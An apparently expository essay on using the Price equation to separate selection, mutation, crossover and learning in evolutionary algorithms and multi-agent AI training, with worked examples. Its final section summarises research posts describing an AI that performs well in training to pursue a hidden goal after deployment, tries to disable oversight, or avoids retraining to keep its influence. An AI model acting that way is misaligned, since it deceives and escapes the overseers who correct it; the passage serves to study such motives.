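Willis and colleagues attributed cooperation in small groups to group selection without calculating the Price equation's between-group term. Researchers who study evolving programs have calculated the equation's terms in every generation of a run, but they used the version without groups. Proposals that include several levels of selection, such as Frank's law, are mostly theoretical.

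### Separating selection from mutation and crossover

Evolutionary algorithms solve problems by copying the better candidate solutions and altering the copies. Mutation changes a copy at random, and crossover combines parts of two parents. In a genetic algorithm, each solution is a string called a chromosome. For years, John Holland's Schema Theorem of 1975 was the usual explanation of why these algorithms work. A schema is a pattern that many chromosomes share, such as "starts with 10". According to the theorem, short schemas with above-average fitness spread through the population.

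*The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) shows that the schema theorem can't be used to judge how well a genetic algorithm searches. Suppose one chromosome is excellent, all others are equally bad, and the population already contains the excellent one. Patterns from that chromosome will spread, as the theorem predicts, but crossover will mostly break it up and produce more bad solutions.

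Altenberg used the Price equation to work out what a genetic algorithm needs to search well. The equation works for any measurable property of a chromosome, and the choice of property determines what the result means. If the property is "contains this pattern", the equation yields the Schema Theorem. If it is "has a fitness above some high threshold", the equation describes how often the algorithm produces excellent solutions. For the algorithm to beat random search, fitter parents must generally be more likely to have excellent offspring, unless the offspring are already better than random guesses on average. The choice of property matters for agents too. A developer who tracks how often agents send messages will learn about selection on messaging, which may have little to do with helping.

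In the ordinary equation, mutation and crossover both fall into the transmission term. In 2003, Potter, Bassett and De Jong, in *Visualizing Evolvability with Price’s Equation*, gave each of them its own term. With z as the trait and w as the number of offspring, the equation becomes

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz from crossover) + E(w Δz from mutation)

To calculate the last two terms, the program measures each offspring's trait before and after each operation.

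A year later, the same three researchers, Bassett, Potter and De Jong, applied this to a design decision in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*. They used a standard test problem with 30 variables and many misleading peaks. They had already settled on crossover and on a population of 500 parents with 1,000 offspring, and had to choose between two kinds of mutation. Fixed mutation always made random changes of the same typical size, while adaptive mutation adjusted the size during the run. In 100 runs of each version, both consistently reached the best solution, but fixed mutation got there sooner.

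The trait in the equation was the solution's score on the problem. With fixed mutation, the average effects of crossover and mutation were both close to zero, but both still mattered because selection can only choose among solutions that something else has produced. Suppose an operation improves one offspring in ten by 9 points and makes the other nine worse by 1 point each. Its average effect is zero, but if the next round of selection keeps only the improved offspring, the average score rises by 9 points, and the whole rise is counted in the equation's selection term.

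Bassett and colleagues therefore also measured how much each operation's effects varied between offspring. In the early generations, the effects of crossover varied widely and those of fixed mutation very little, so crossover apparently did most of the exploring. Adaptive mutation lowered scores considerably on average, and the effects of crossover stayed large until about generation 50. The researchers concluded that crossover was repairing damage from mutation during that time, and they chose fixed mutation. The scores already favoured that choice, so the measurements provided an explanation but did not change the decision. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by changing the amount of crossover.

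Bassett and colleagues also describe work by Langdon and Poli, who tracked how often evolving programs used each basic building block and applied the Price equation to identify probable causes of poor runs.

Bashir (2011), in *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization*, used the operator terms to decide when to stop a run. Crossover changes nothing if the two parents are identical, so its effects shrink as a population loses variety. Bashir proposed stopping when the band one standard deviation either side of crossover's average effect was at most 0.01 wide. This worked when the algorithm repeatedly drew two solutions and copied the better one. When it copied solutions in proportion to their scores, the effects of selection, crossover and mutation all fluctuated around zero and gave no usable signal. Bashir chose the 0.01 threshold by trial and left how it depends on other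 settings to future work.

An average can also be the wrong thing to track. In *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection*, Bassett, Potter and De Jong point out that people who use evolutionary algorithms usually want the best solution, not a good average, and they adapt the equation to follow the top of the distribution. For teams of agents, the bottom may matter more, because a few agents that sabotage their teammates can do great harm while barely changing the average level of cooperation.

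### Strong selection on a trait that hardly changes

*Is information a selectable trait?* (Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami, 2014) applied the equation to digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves. The organisms lived in Avida, a simulated environment where programs that perform certain logical operations get more processing time and so reproduce faster. Mutations occurred when a program miscopied an instruction.

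The researchers wanted to know whether selection favours information, meaning how much of a program's code matters for its survival in its environment. They estimated this by replacing each instruction in turn with each of the 25 alternatives and testing the resulting program. An instruction contained no information if every replacement was harmless and the maximum if every replacement was harmful.

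The main experiment followed 400 organisms, each 100 instructions long, for 14,000 generations and needed more than 10 billion fitness tests. The first organism used about 15 instructions to copy itself, and the other 85 did nothing. The information in the population rose as more of those 85 became useful.

In a typical generation, the selection term for information was clearly positive because organisms with more information left more offspring, and the transmission term was clearly negative because mutation destroyed much of the gain. The two terms nearly cancelled, so average information changed little even though selection was strong. In the earlier two-group example, copying errors hid selection for cooperation in the same way.

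Mirmomeni and colleagues call the distance between the two terms the "Price equation gap" and use it to indicate the strength of selection. As a check, they tracked a trait that should be neutral, the difference in frequency between two instructions that do nothing when executed, and found that both terms were indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment where programs could change length, the gap for length was small. Length first fell and later rose at times, so selection in opposite directions may have cancelled out over the run.

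But comparing gaps between traits is risky. The length experiment had 1,400 organisms and a much lower mutation rate than the information experiment, and a lower mutation rate by itself tends to reduce the gap. Mirmomeni and colleagues also argue that information causes fitness, because it is hard to see how fitness could cause information. That may be right, but the covariance only weakly supports it, since they calculated information from fitness tests.

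In the information experiment, the two sides of the equation matched closely but not perfectly. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the small population, but the equation balances in a population of any size if the records are complete, so approximations in the records are a more likely cause. For example, organisms in Avida can live through several generations, so the researchers had to count each survivor as its own offspring. A developer can also compare the two sides to find mistakes in a training log.

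Mirmomeni and colleagues mention that others have even applied the equation to the selection of music loops.

### Traits that are not numbers

Some traits have no meaningful average. In Huynh and colleagues' simulation, for example, agents differed in which of five language models they ran on. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, derives a version of the equation for categorical traits that describes how selection changes the distribution of types in a population.

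Mann represents each type as a list of zeros with a single one. With three types, the lists are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Averaging these lists over a population gives the share of each type. If copies are exact, selection changes the share of a type by

share × (average fitness of the type − average fitness of the population) / average fitness of the population

If copies can change type, each share also needs a transmission term.

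This can reveal selection that the ordinary equation misses. Suppose a third of the agents always cooperate, a third cooperate half the time, and a third never cooperate. Agents in the middle third leave no copies, and all others leave 1.5 each on average. Cooperation averages 50% before and after copying, and its covariance with fitness is zero. But the middle type disappears, and each extreme type grows from a third to half of the population. The terms for the three types are +1/6, −1/3 and +1/6.

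Mann notes that people could already represent categories with numbers, as in Altenberg's "contains this pattern", but argues that the new form draws attention to the whole distribution. The approach also extends to several levels, so a developer could calculate between-group and within-group terms for each language model in a population of teams.

### Learning as selection within an individual

In 2021, the psychologists Matthias Borgstede and Frank Eggert published a model that puts learning and natural selection into one extended Price equation. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* (Borgstede, 2024) explains and extends the model. The model concerns animals that learn from rewards, but its structure resembles population-based training.

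In the model, an animal that survives from one period to the next counts as its own offspring. Natural selection operates between animals, and learning falls into the transmission term. Borgstede and Eggert divide that term again, treating each animal as a group whose members are separate episodes of its behaviour, such as a day of foraging.

This division meets a difficulty. An animal has only one fitness, so fitness cannot vary between its episodes, and the covariance within the animal would always be zero. The model therefore replaces fitness with an event that predicts it, such as finding food. For one animal, this gives

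w Δb = β Cov(p, b) + δ

Here b is the behaviour, for example hours spent at a feeding place, and Δb is the change in its average. The animal's fitness, w, is its chance of survival in this case. The amount of food found is p, and β is the slope of fitness against food across the population. The remaining term, δ, covers all other changes in behaviour. Borgstede calls this the covariance-based law of effect, after the old psychological principle that animals repeat behaviour that has good results.

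The model predicts that learning depends on how strongly reward varies with behaviour, not on how much reward there is. Suppose an animal spends 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours at a feeding place on four days and finds 10, 14, 18 and 22 grams of food. The covariance is 10, so the animal should spend more time there. If it had found 16 grams every day, the average would be the same but the covariance would be zero, and the food should not change its behaviour. An event that predicts lower fitness has a negative β, so an animal should do less of whatever causes it.

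The original model assumed that animals were alike apart from the behaviour in question. Borgstede's extension divides the population into classes, such as juveniles and adults, and weights each class by how much its members contribute to future generations. The law still holds within each individual under this extension. Borgstede also uses it to argue that learning tends to maximise fitness, which behavioural ecologists often assume without proof.

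The equation holds whatever an animal does, because δ includes any difference. It makes a testable prediction only if δ is negligible or someone can estimate δ separately. The equation also assumes a linear relationship between food and fitness, so van Veelen's objection to badly chosen regressions applies to β.

The law has nearly the same form as the policy gradient, which is also a covariance between reward and behaviour. The important difference is β. In the model, natural selection has shaped animals to respond to events according to how well those events predict fitness. A gradient-trained agent responds to whatever reward the developer supplies, even if agents that earn more of it leave fewer copies, as could have happened with the internal rewards in Capture the Flag. A developer could detect such a conflict by measuring the slope of the number of copies against the internal reward.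 The model's two levels are animals and their episodes, with no teams, so it cannot show by itself whether learning helps or harms teammates.

### Firms of humans and AI agents

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes a multi-level Price equation for organisations that employ both humans and AI agents. The trait is performance, such as the quality of an agent's work. Fitness is an agent's or group's success in gaining influence or resources. A researcher might measure a human's fitness by promotions and an AI agent's by how often the organisation deploys it. Harré distinguishes performance from fitness because a team can do excellent work and still lose its budget.

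The equation adds up five terms:

| Term | Fitness of | Performance of |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | Each group | The same group, on average |
| Within groups, humans | Each human | The same human |
| Within groups, AI agents | Each AI agent | The same AI agent |
| Cross term 1 | Each human | The AI agents in the same group |
| Cross term 2 | Each AI agent | The humans in the same group |

The cross terms are unusual because they compare the fitness of one agent with the performance of another. Harré calculates them over pairs of one human and one AI agent, and gives each pair a weight, ω, for how closely the two work together:

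cross term 1 = Σ ω (w of human − human average) × (performance of AI − AI average) / Σ ω

If every pair has the same weight, a cross term is zero, because the differences from each average add up to zero. The cross terms therefore measure who works with whom. Suppose a group has two humans with fitness 1 and 3 and two AI agents with performance 0 and 2. Cross term 1 is 1 if the more successful human works only with the better AI agent and the other human only with the worse one, and 0 if everybody works equally with everybody.

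This may be worth knowing, but it does not belong in a sum that is supposed to equal the change in average performance. If both humans in the same example have a performance of 1 and both AI agents have a fitness of 2, exact copying leaves average performance at 1, because the humans differ only in fitness and the AI agents only in performance. Yet Harré's equation gives a total of 1, instead of 0, when the pairs are matched.

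The equation can also miss a real change. Suppose every group has two humans with fitness 1 and performance 0, and two AI agents with fitness 3 and performance 1. AI agents then grow from half of the population to three quarters, and average performance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. All five of Harré's terms are zero, because there is no variation between groups, among the humans or among the AI agents. The equation therefore omits the replacement of humans by AI agents, which is perhaps the change that matters most here.

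The law of total covariance gives a split that does balance. Within a group, it weights the human and AI terms by each kind's share of the members, and replaces the cross terms with

share of humans × share of AI agents × difference in average fitness × difference in average performance

In the replacement example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives the rise of 0.25.

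Harré's equation also has no transmission term, so it leaves out what humans learn and how developers update AI agents. Yet Harré stresses elsewhere that AI agents adapt much faster than people or institutions.

Harré did not fit the equation to any data. The paper's case studies of algorithmic trading, Amazon's automated shift scheduling, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and lobster fishing in Maine are qualitative, and Harré calculates no covariance for any of them. Harré lists measuring the cross terms in a real organisation as an open question. The claim that inclusive institutions strengthen selection between groups, while extractive ones favour selection within groups, is therefore a hypothesis.

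### Rewarding agents for their relatives' success

Wang and colleagues used evolution to find how much agents should value other players' rewards. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) instead draws on kin selection and sets these values with artificial genes. Each agent has a list of genes that affects only rewards. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus the sum of the other agents' payoffs, each weighted by the share of genes the two agents have in common.

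In the first experiment, 64 agents played prisoner's dilemmas. Each had a different combination of six genes, and each gene had two variants. An agent that cooperated lost c and its partner gained b. The agents learned by Q-learning and could recognise individual partners but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with a partner when h, the share of genes the two had in common, was greater than c/b. When agents learned only from their own payoffs, all of them defected.

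Rosseau and colleagues compare this result with Hamilton's rule. The two match because cooperating changes an agent's reward by hb − c, so any method that learns to maximise this reward will cooperate when hb is greater than c. The experiment confirms that Q-learning found the best action, but it doesn't test whether evolution would favour that action.

The share of common genes, h, also differs from the relatedness in Hamilton's rule, which compares two agents' similarity with the population average. Two agents drawn at random from this population have half their genes in common on average, so a partner with h = 0.5 is no more similar than a random one and has a relatedness of zero. The agents would still cooperate with it whenever b was more than twice c. In this experiment, relatedness is 2h − 1, so a partner with three quarters of its genes in common has a relatedness of only 0.5. A developer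 who wants rewards that match natural selection would have to correct for this difference.

In the second experiment, agents could not recognise partners, so they had to treat them all alike. They lived in eight communities of eight, and all members of a community had the same genes. Cooperation was more common when more of an agent's partners came from its own community, which is the effect of assortment. Fewer agents cooperated without the genetic reward, but some still did.

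These agents stored their learned values in simple tables. Rosseau and colleagues left deep neural networks, and agents that reproduce and mutate, to future work. They also did not calculate the Price equation's between-group and within-group terms, which would be awkward in some populations. For example, one agent could share 60% of its genes with each of two others that share only 20% with each other. It might then cooperate with both while those two fight each other, and no division into separate groups would fit the three agents well. The kin selection version avoids this problem because it needs only the similarity between agents and their partners.

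## How could one measure the level of selection in a training run?

Most of the machine-learning studies described so far either trained teams without calculating the Price equation's terms or calculated the terms for agents that had no teams. A developer who copies agents between rounds of training could train teams and also calculate the terms. The procedure proposed below combines methods that researchers have used separately.

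1. Choose a trait by its effect on other agents.
2. Decide which agents form a group.
3. Record every agent's trait, group, parent and number of copies.
4. After each round of copying, calculate the between-group, within-group and transmission terms.
5. Fit the contextual regression, which separates the effect of an agent's own trait from that of its team's average.
6. Repeat the run with random copying.
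7. Regroup the agents or change the reward, and check whether the terms move as predicted.

*Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (Markovitch, Witkowski and Virgo, 2018), a study of simulated chemistry, offers a precedent for the third and fourth steps. It treated molecules as the individuals and small clusters of molecules as the groups. A molecule that drew another into its cluster counted as the new molecule's parent. When a cluster reached 100 molecules, it split in two, and the program removed another cluster at random. The researchers logged every molecule's parent and calculated all three terms from each split to the next. They point out that the equation needs only the old population, the new population, every member's trait values, and a record of which old member each new member came from.

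### Choosing the trait and the groups

To find out whether a behaviour helps teammates, a developer can replay the same episodes after replacing one agent with another that shows less of the behaviour. If the teammates then receive less reward, the behaviour helped them, and its frequency is a suitable trait.

The choice of trait matters because some measures of behavior would not work in the Price equation. Wang and colleagues matched similar agents in two apple-picking games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup they matched agents by time spent cleaning, which would also work as a trait. In Harvest they used how far an agent's return fell below its group's average. Differences from a group's average always add up to zero, so every group would have the same average trait and the between-group term would be zero whatever the agents did. A better trait for Harvest might be how late in the episode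 an agent picks its apples, since the researchers used the average time of picking to measure how well a group preserved its supply.

A behaviour that looks like help can also happen by accident. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* checks for this by comparing how often simulated robots helped a visible partner with how often they helped an invisible one, which they could do only by chance. Robots that had evolved with random partners helped the visible partner less often, which means they were avoiding helping. Without this comparison, their low rate of helping could have reflected either avoidance or indifference.

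The developer should choose the trait before the run, because a trait chosen because it spread is likely to have a positive selection term. Markovitch and colleagues chose theirs, membership in a certain set of molecule types, because they already knew which kind of cluster tended to emerge. This was reasonable for a demonstration, but a developer who discovers an interesting trait in one run should test it in a new one.

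A group should consist of agents whose actions affect one another's reward. The developer must also decide how to count a group's success. Martins and Nomura distinguish studies of how individual traits change in a population divided into groups from studies of how the groups themselves multiply or die out. In training, the first approach counts the copies that a team's members leave, and the second counts the new teams that a team founds. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* applies the Price equation in both ways to a simulation in which individuals formed colonies. If teams break up after every round, only counting the members' copies makes sense.

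Recording parentage doesn't have to take much programming. *Phylotrack* (2024) describes a software library that can record exact family trees for any population of digital individuals that copy themselves. Agents also need enough episodes for the trait and the score used for copying to settle. Wang and colleagues, for example, let agents train for 4 million steps before evolution could act on them.

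### One round of copying

Suppose a population has four agents in two teams. The trait is how often an agent cooperates. An agent that stays in the population counts as one of its own copies.

| Agent | Team | Cooperation rate | Copies | Copies' cooperation rate after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| D | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0 |

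Average cooperation is 0.55 and average fitness is 1. Team 1 is 0.25 above average in cooperation and 0.5 above average in fitness, while team 2 is below average by the same amounts. The between-group term is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.125.

In both teams, the less cooperative agent left one more copy than its teammate. The covariance is −0.05 in team 1 and −0.10 in team 2, so the within-group term is −0.075. Together, the two selection terms raise average cooperation by 0.05, to 0.60.

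Learning then lowers every copy's cooperation rate by 0.1, which more than cancels the increase from copying. The transmission term is therefore −0.1, and average cooperation ends at 0.50.

The contextual regression gives b₁ = −3 for an agent's own cooperation and b₂ = 5 for its team's average. Among agents in equally cooperative teams, one that cooperates 10 percentage points more leaves 0.3 fewer copies. Among equally cooperative agents, one whose team averages 10 points more cooperation leaves 0.5 more copies.

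These coefficients are rough, because the slope of fitness against cooperation is −5 in team 1 and −2.5 in team 2, and the regression fits both with a single slope of −3. Adding the product of an agent's trait and its team's average to the regression would make it fit perfectly, but only because four coefficients can fit any four such agents. Van Veelen warns against using too many terms as well as too few.

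The result also depends on recording the right groups. Suppose the log wrongly listed A and C as one team and B and D as the other. The between-group term would be −0.075 and the within-group term +0.125. The total would still be 0.05, but the developer would conclude that competition between teams had harmed cooperation and competition within teams had helped it. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses the Price equation to compare how strong selection is when a population is divided in different ways. Such comparisons can be informative, but a developer studying teamwork should use the division that matches who played together.

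### What happens when copying is random

Random copying can easily produce terms as large as those in the example. Suppose the developer fills each of the four places in the next round by drawing a parent at random, with every agent equally likely on each draw. Over many repetitions the terms will average zero, but they will vary from one repetition to the next.

| | Result in the example | Standard deviation under random copying |
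|---|---|---|
| Between-group term | +0.125 | 0.125 |
| Within-group term | −0.075 | 0.079 |
| Both together | +0.05 | 0.148 |

Random copying could easily produce any of the three results. The population would need about 140 agents, with the same amount of variation, for a total of 0.05 to be twice its standard deviation. Repeating a small run many times would also help. Using successive rounds of one run would help less, because the same families of agents appear in each round.

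The developer can measure this noise directly with a neutral run, in which agents are copied at random and nothing else changes. The same run shows whether the copying process itself pushes a trait in one direction. The simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built in 2026 is a good model for such controls, although its agents had no teams and the researchers did not use the Price equation.

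In that study, reworded copies of successful agents' prompts replaced agents that went bankrupt. The twenty agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every arithmetic answer. In one market they were fined 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other they paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The neutral condition had no money, and each round reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two random agents.

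The researchers ran each of the three conditions ten times, using the same sets of problems for each condition. They treated each run as a single data point, because agents descended from the same prompt are not independent.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Agents replaced per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 0.74 |
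| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.99 |
| Random copying | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 2 |

If each market is compared with its own first round, selection appears to have raised accuracy by 57 percentage points in one market and lowered it by 27 in the other. If both are compared with the last round of the neutral condition instead, the rise is 27 points and the fall is 57. Both differences from the neutral condition were statistically significant, as was the lower token use in the market that charged for tokens. The higher token use in the market with fines was not significant, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute it to selection.

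The market with fines had fewer than half as many replacements per round as the neutral condition, so its prompts were reworded less. If rewording improves prompts by itself, which results from the neutral condition suggest but do not establish, the comparison probably understates selection in that market. A developer should make as many copies in a neutral run as in the run under study.

The neutral condition also helps interpret family trees. Random copying alone reduced the twenty original prompts to an average of 6.7 lineages, so the loss of most lineages is not evidence of selection. The market that charged for tokens kept an average of 1.3, and in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from one original prompt.

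The effect of a language model's rewriting on a trait can depend on small details. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) repeatedly asked a model to alter a short program that steers an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid version as the next input, forming chains of 300 steps. Ordinary random mutation produced about 143 different program structures per chain. With the language model, 87% of chains produced fewer than 20, and most changes only swapped details such as "left" for "right".

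The wording of the request made a large difference. Asking for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 structures per chain, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Requests with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results. Results also differed between models, although the researchers ran only one chain for each combination of model and request. They suggest running such chains without selection to find prompts that keep producing new programs. The experiments used one very simple programming language, so the figures may not carry over to agents' prompts. Still, a developer who changes the rewriting prompt or model should repeat the neutral run.

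If rewriting makes all agents alike, it also shrinks both selection terms towards zero, however strongly the copying rule favours cooperation.

### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 under random copying, so selection did not create it.

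Frank gives a formula that separates selection on a trait from selection on something correlated with it. If z is accuracy, y is token use and copies are exact, then

w̄ Δz̄ = β₁ Var(z) + β₂ Cov(y, z)

Here β₁ is the effect of accuracy on fitness among agents with equal token use, and β₂ is the effect of token use on fitness among agents with equal accuracy. Suppose β₁ is zero, and an agent whose token use is one standard deviation above average leaves 0.5 fewer copies than average. If average fitness is 1 and the correlation between accuracy and token use is 0.82, copying lowers average token use by 0.5 standard deviations and average accuracy by 0.41.

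The same thing could happen to helping. Suppose agents help their teammates by sending them messages, and the developer penalizes each agent for the tokens it writes. Helpful agents will leave fewer copies than their teammates, so the within-group term for helping will be negative. The developer might conclude that teammates were exploiting the helpers, when the cause was the token penalty.

Adding token use to the regression can reveal this, but strongly correlated traits are hard to separate. With a correlation of 0.82, each effect's estimate has about three times the variance it would have if the traits were uncorrelated. A regression also can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded. Removing the charge for a few rounds is a more direct test. If the within-group term for helping then rises to zero, the charge was probably responsible.

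### Changing the groups or the reward

The regression from the four-agent example predicts what happens if the developer changes the teams. The table assumes that b₁ and b₂ stay the same when the teams change and that each team's number of copies stays the same when the reward changes.

| Change | Between-group term | Within-group term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| Fill each of four teams with clones of one agent | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |
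| Put A with D, and B with C | 0.005 | −0.255 | −0.25 |
| Score teammates on their shared result | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

Only the direction of the third row's result is reliable, because the regression predicts −0.3 copies for agent A, which is impossible. In the last row, the within-group term will be zero only on average, because teammates with the same score can still leave different numbers of copies by chance.

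If the total changes as predicted when the developer regroups the agents, that is good evidence that teammates' cooperation affects how many copies an agent leaves. For a private skill, such as steering through a maze alone, regrouping would move selection from one term to the other, but the total would stay the same.

The developer should switch off learning for the first round after regrouping the agents. Otherwise, the agents may adapt to their new teammates before the developer measures the trait, which would mix the effects of regrouping and learning.

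Several experiments have made changes of this kind and measured the long-run result. In the robot study that used invisible partners, the robots in each population of 100 worked either with clones of themselves or with random partners. In ten runs of each arrangement, helping had risen to high levels after 500 generations in the populations that worked with clones and was very low in the others. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that altruism among simulated foraging robots depended on their relatedness and on how much helping lowered the helper's fitness and raised that of others. Wang and colleagues varied both the matching of agents and the sharing of reward networks. Calculating the Price equation's terms in every round of such experiments would also show whether cooperation rose through copying or through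 learning, and at which level copying favoured it.

### Where the measurements fall short

The selection term can be positive in one round and negative in the next. In the four-agent example, selection favours cooperation only if more than 60% of the variance in cooperation lies between teams. In the first round, 71% did. After copying and learning, the four new agents cooperate at rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. However the developer pairs them, at most 44% of the variance lies between teams. With the same b₁ and b₂, the total selection term becomes −0.07 or −0.22, depending on the pairing.

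*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* also notes that, for songs people learn from one another, the covariances may change in the next generation. A developer who knows the rules for copying, grouping and teaching agents can simulate the next round instead of assuming the covariances will stay the same.

Very small populations cause problems besides noise. When Markovitch and colleagues simulated only two clusters, every split removed the other cluster, and all later molecules descended from the one that had split, so they showed results only for three or more clusters. A training run with two teams has the same problem if copying one team always replaces the other.

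Chance variation in the number of copies individuals leave can also favour a trait when population size varies. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains that evolution depends on the variability of an individual's fitness as well as its average. Suppose a population has one cooperator, which always leaves one copy, and one defector, which leaves none or two with equal probability. Both average one copy, but the share of cooperators goes from 50% to either 100% or 33%, which averages 67%. Keeping the total number of copies fixed removes this effect.

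If all agents share one network trained by gradient descent, there are no lineages to record, so the developer has to treat actions as the individuals instead.

Even complete records show only what agents did, not why they did it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three kinds of motivation that can lead to highly rewarded behaviour. An AI might pursue reward, or something closely tied to being selected. It might have a different long-term goal and perform well in training so it can pursue that goal after deployment. Or it might have a collection of narrower habits that happened to score well.

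Agents of all three kinds could help their teammates equally often and leave the same number of copies, so the Price equation would give the same result for each. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that they could still behave very differently after deployment. For example, an AI with a long-term goal might try to disable oversight, while one with narrow habits would be less likely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. The post also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out an AI's reflection on its goals, which might influence its motives more than anything else.

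The first post describes an experiment that can separate some of these motives. The developer credibly offers a high reward for harmful behaviour, which in a team could mean sabotaging a teammate. An agent that helps only to earn reward should accept. An agent that wants to keep its influence after training may refuse, because accepting would lead the developer to retrain it. An agent that values its teammates' success would also refuse, so a refusal does not show which of these two motives the agent has.
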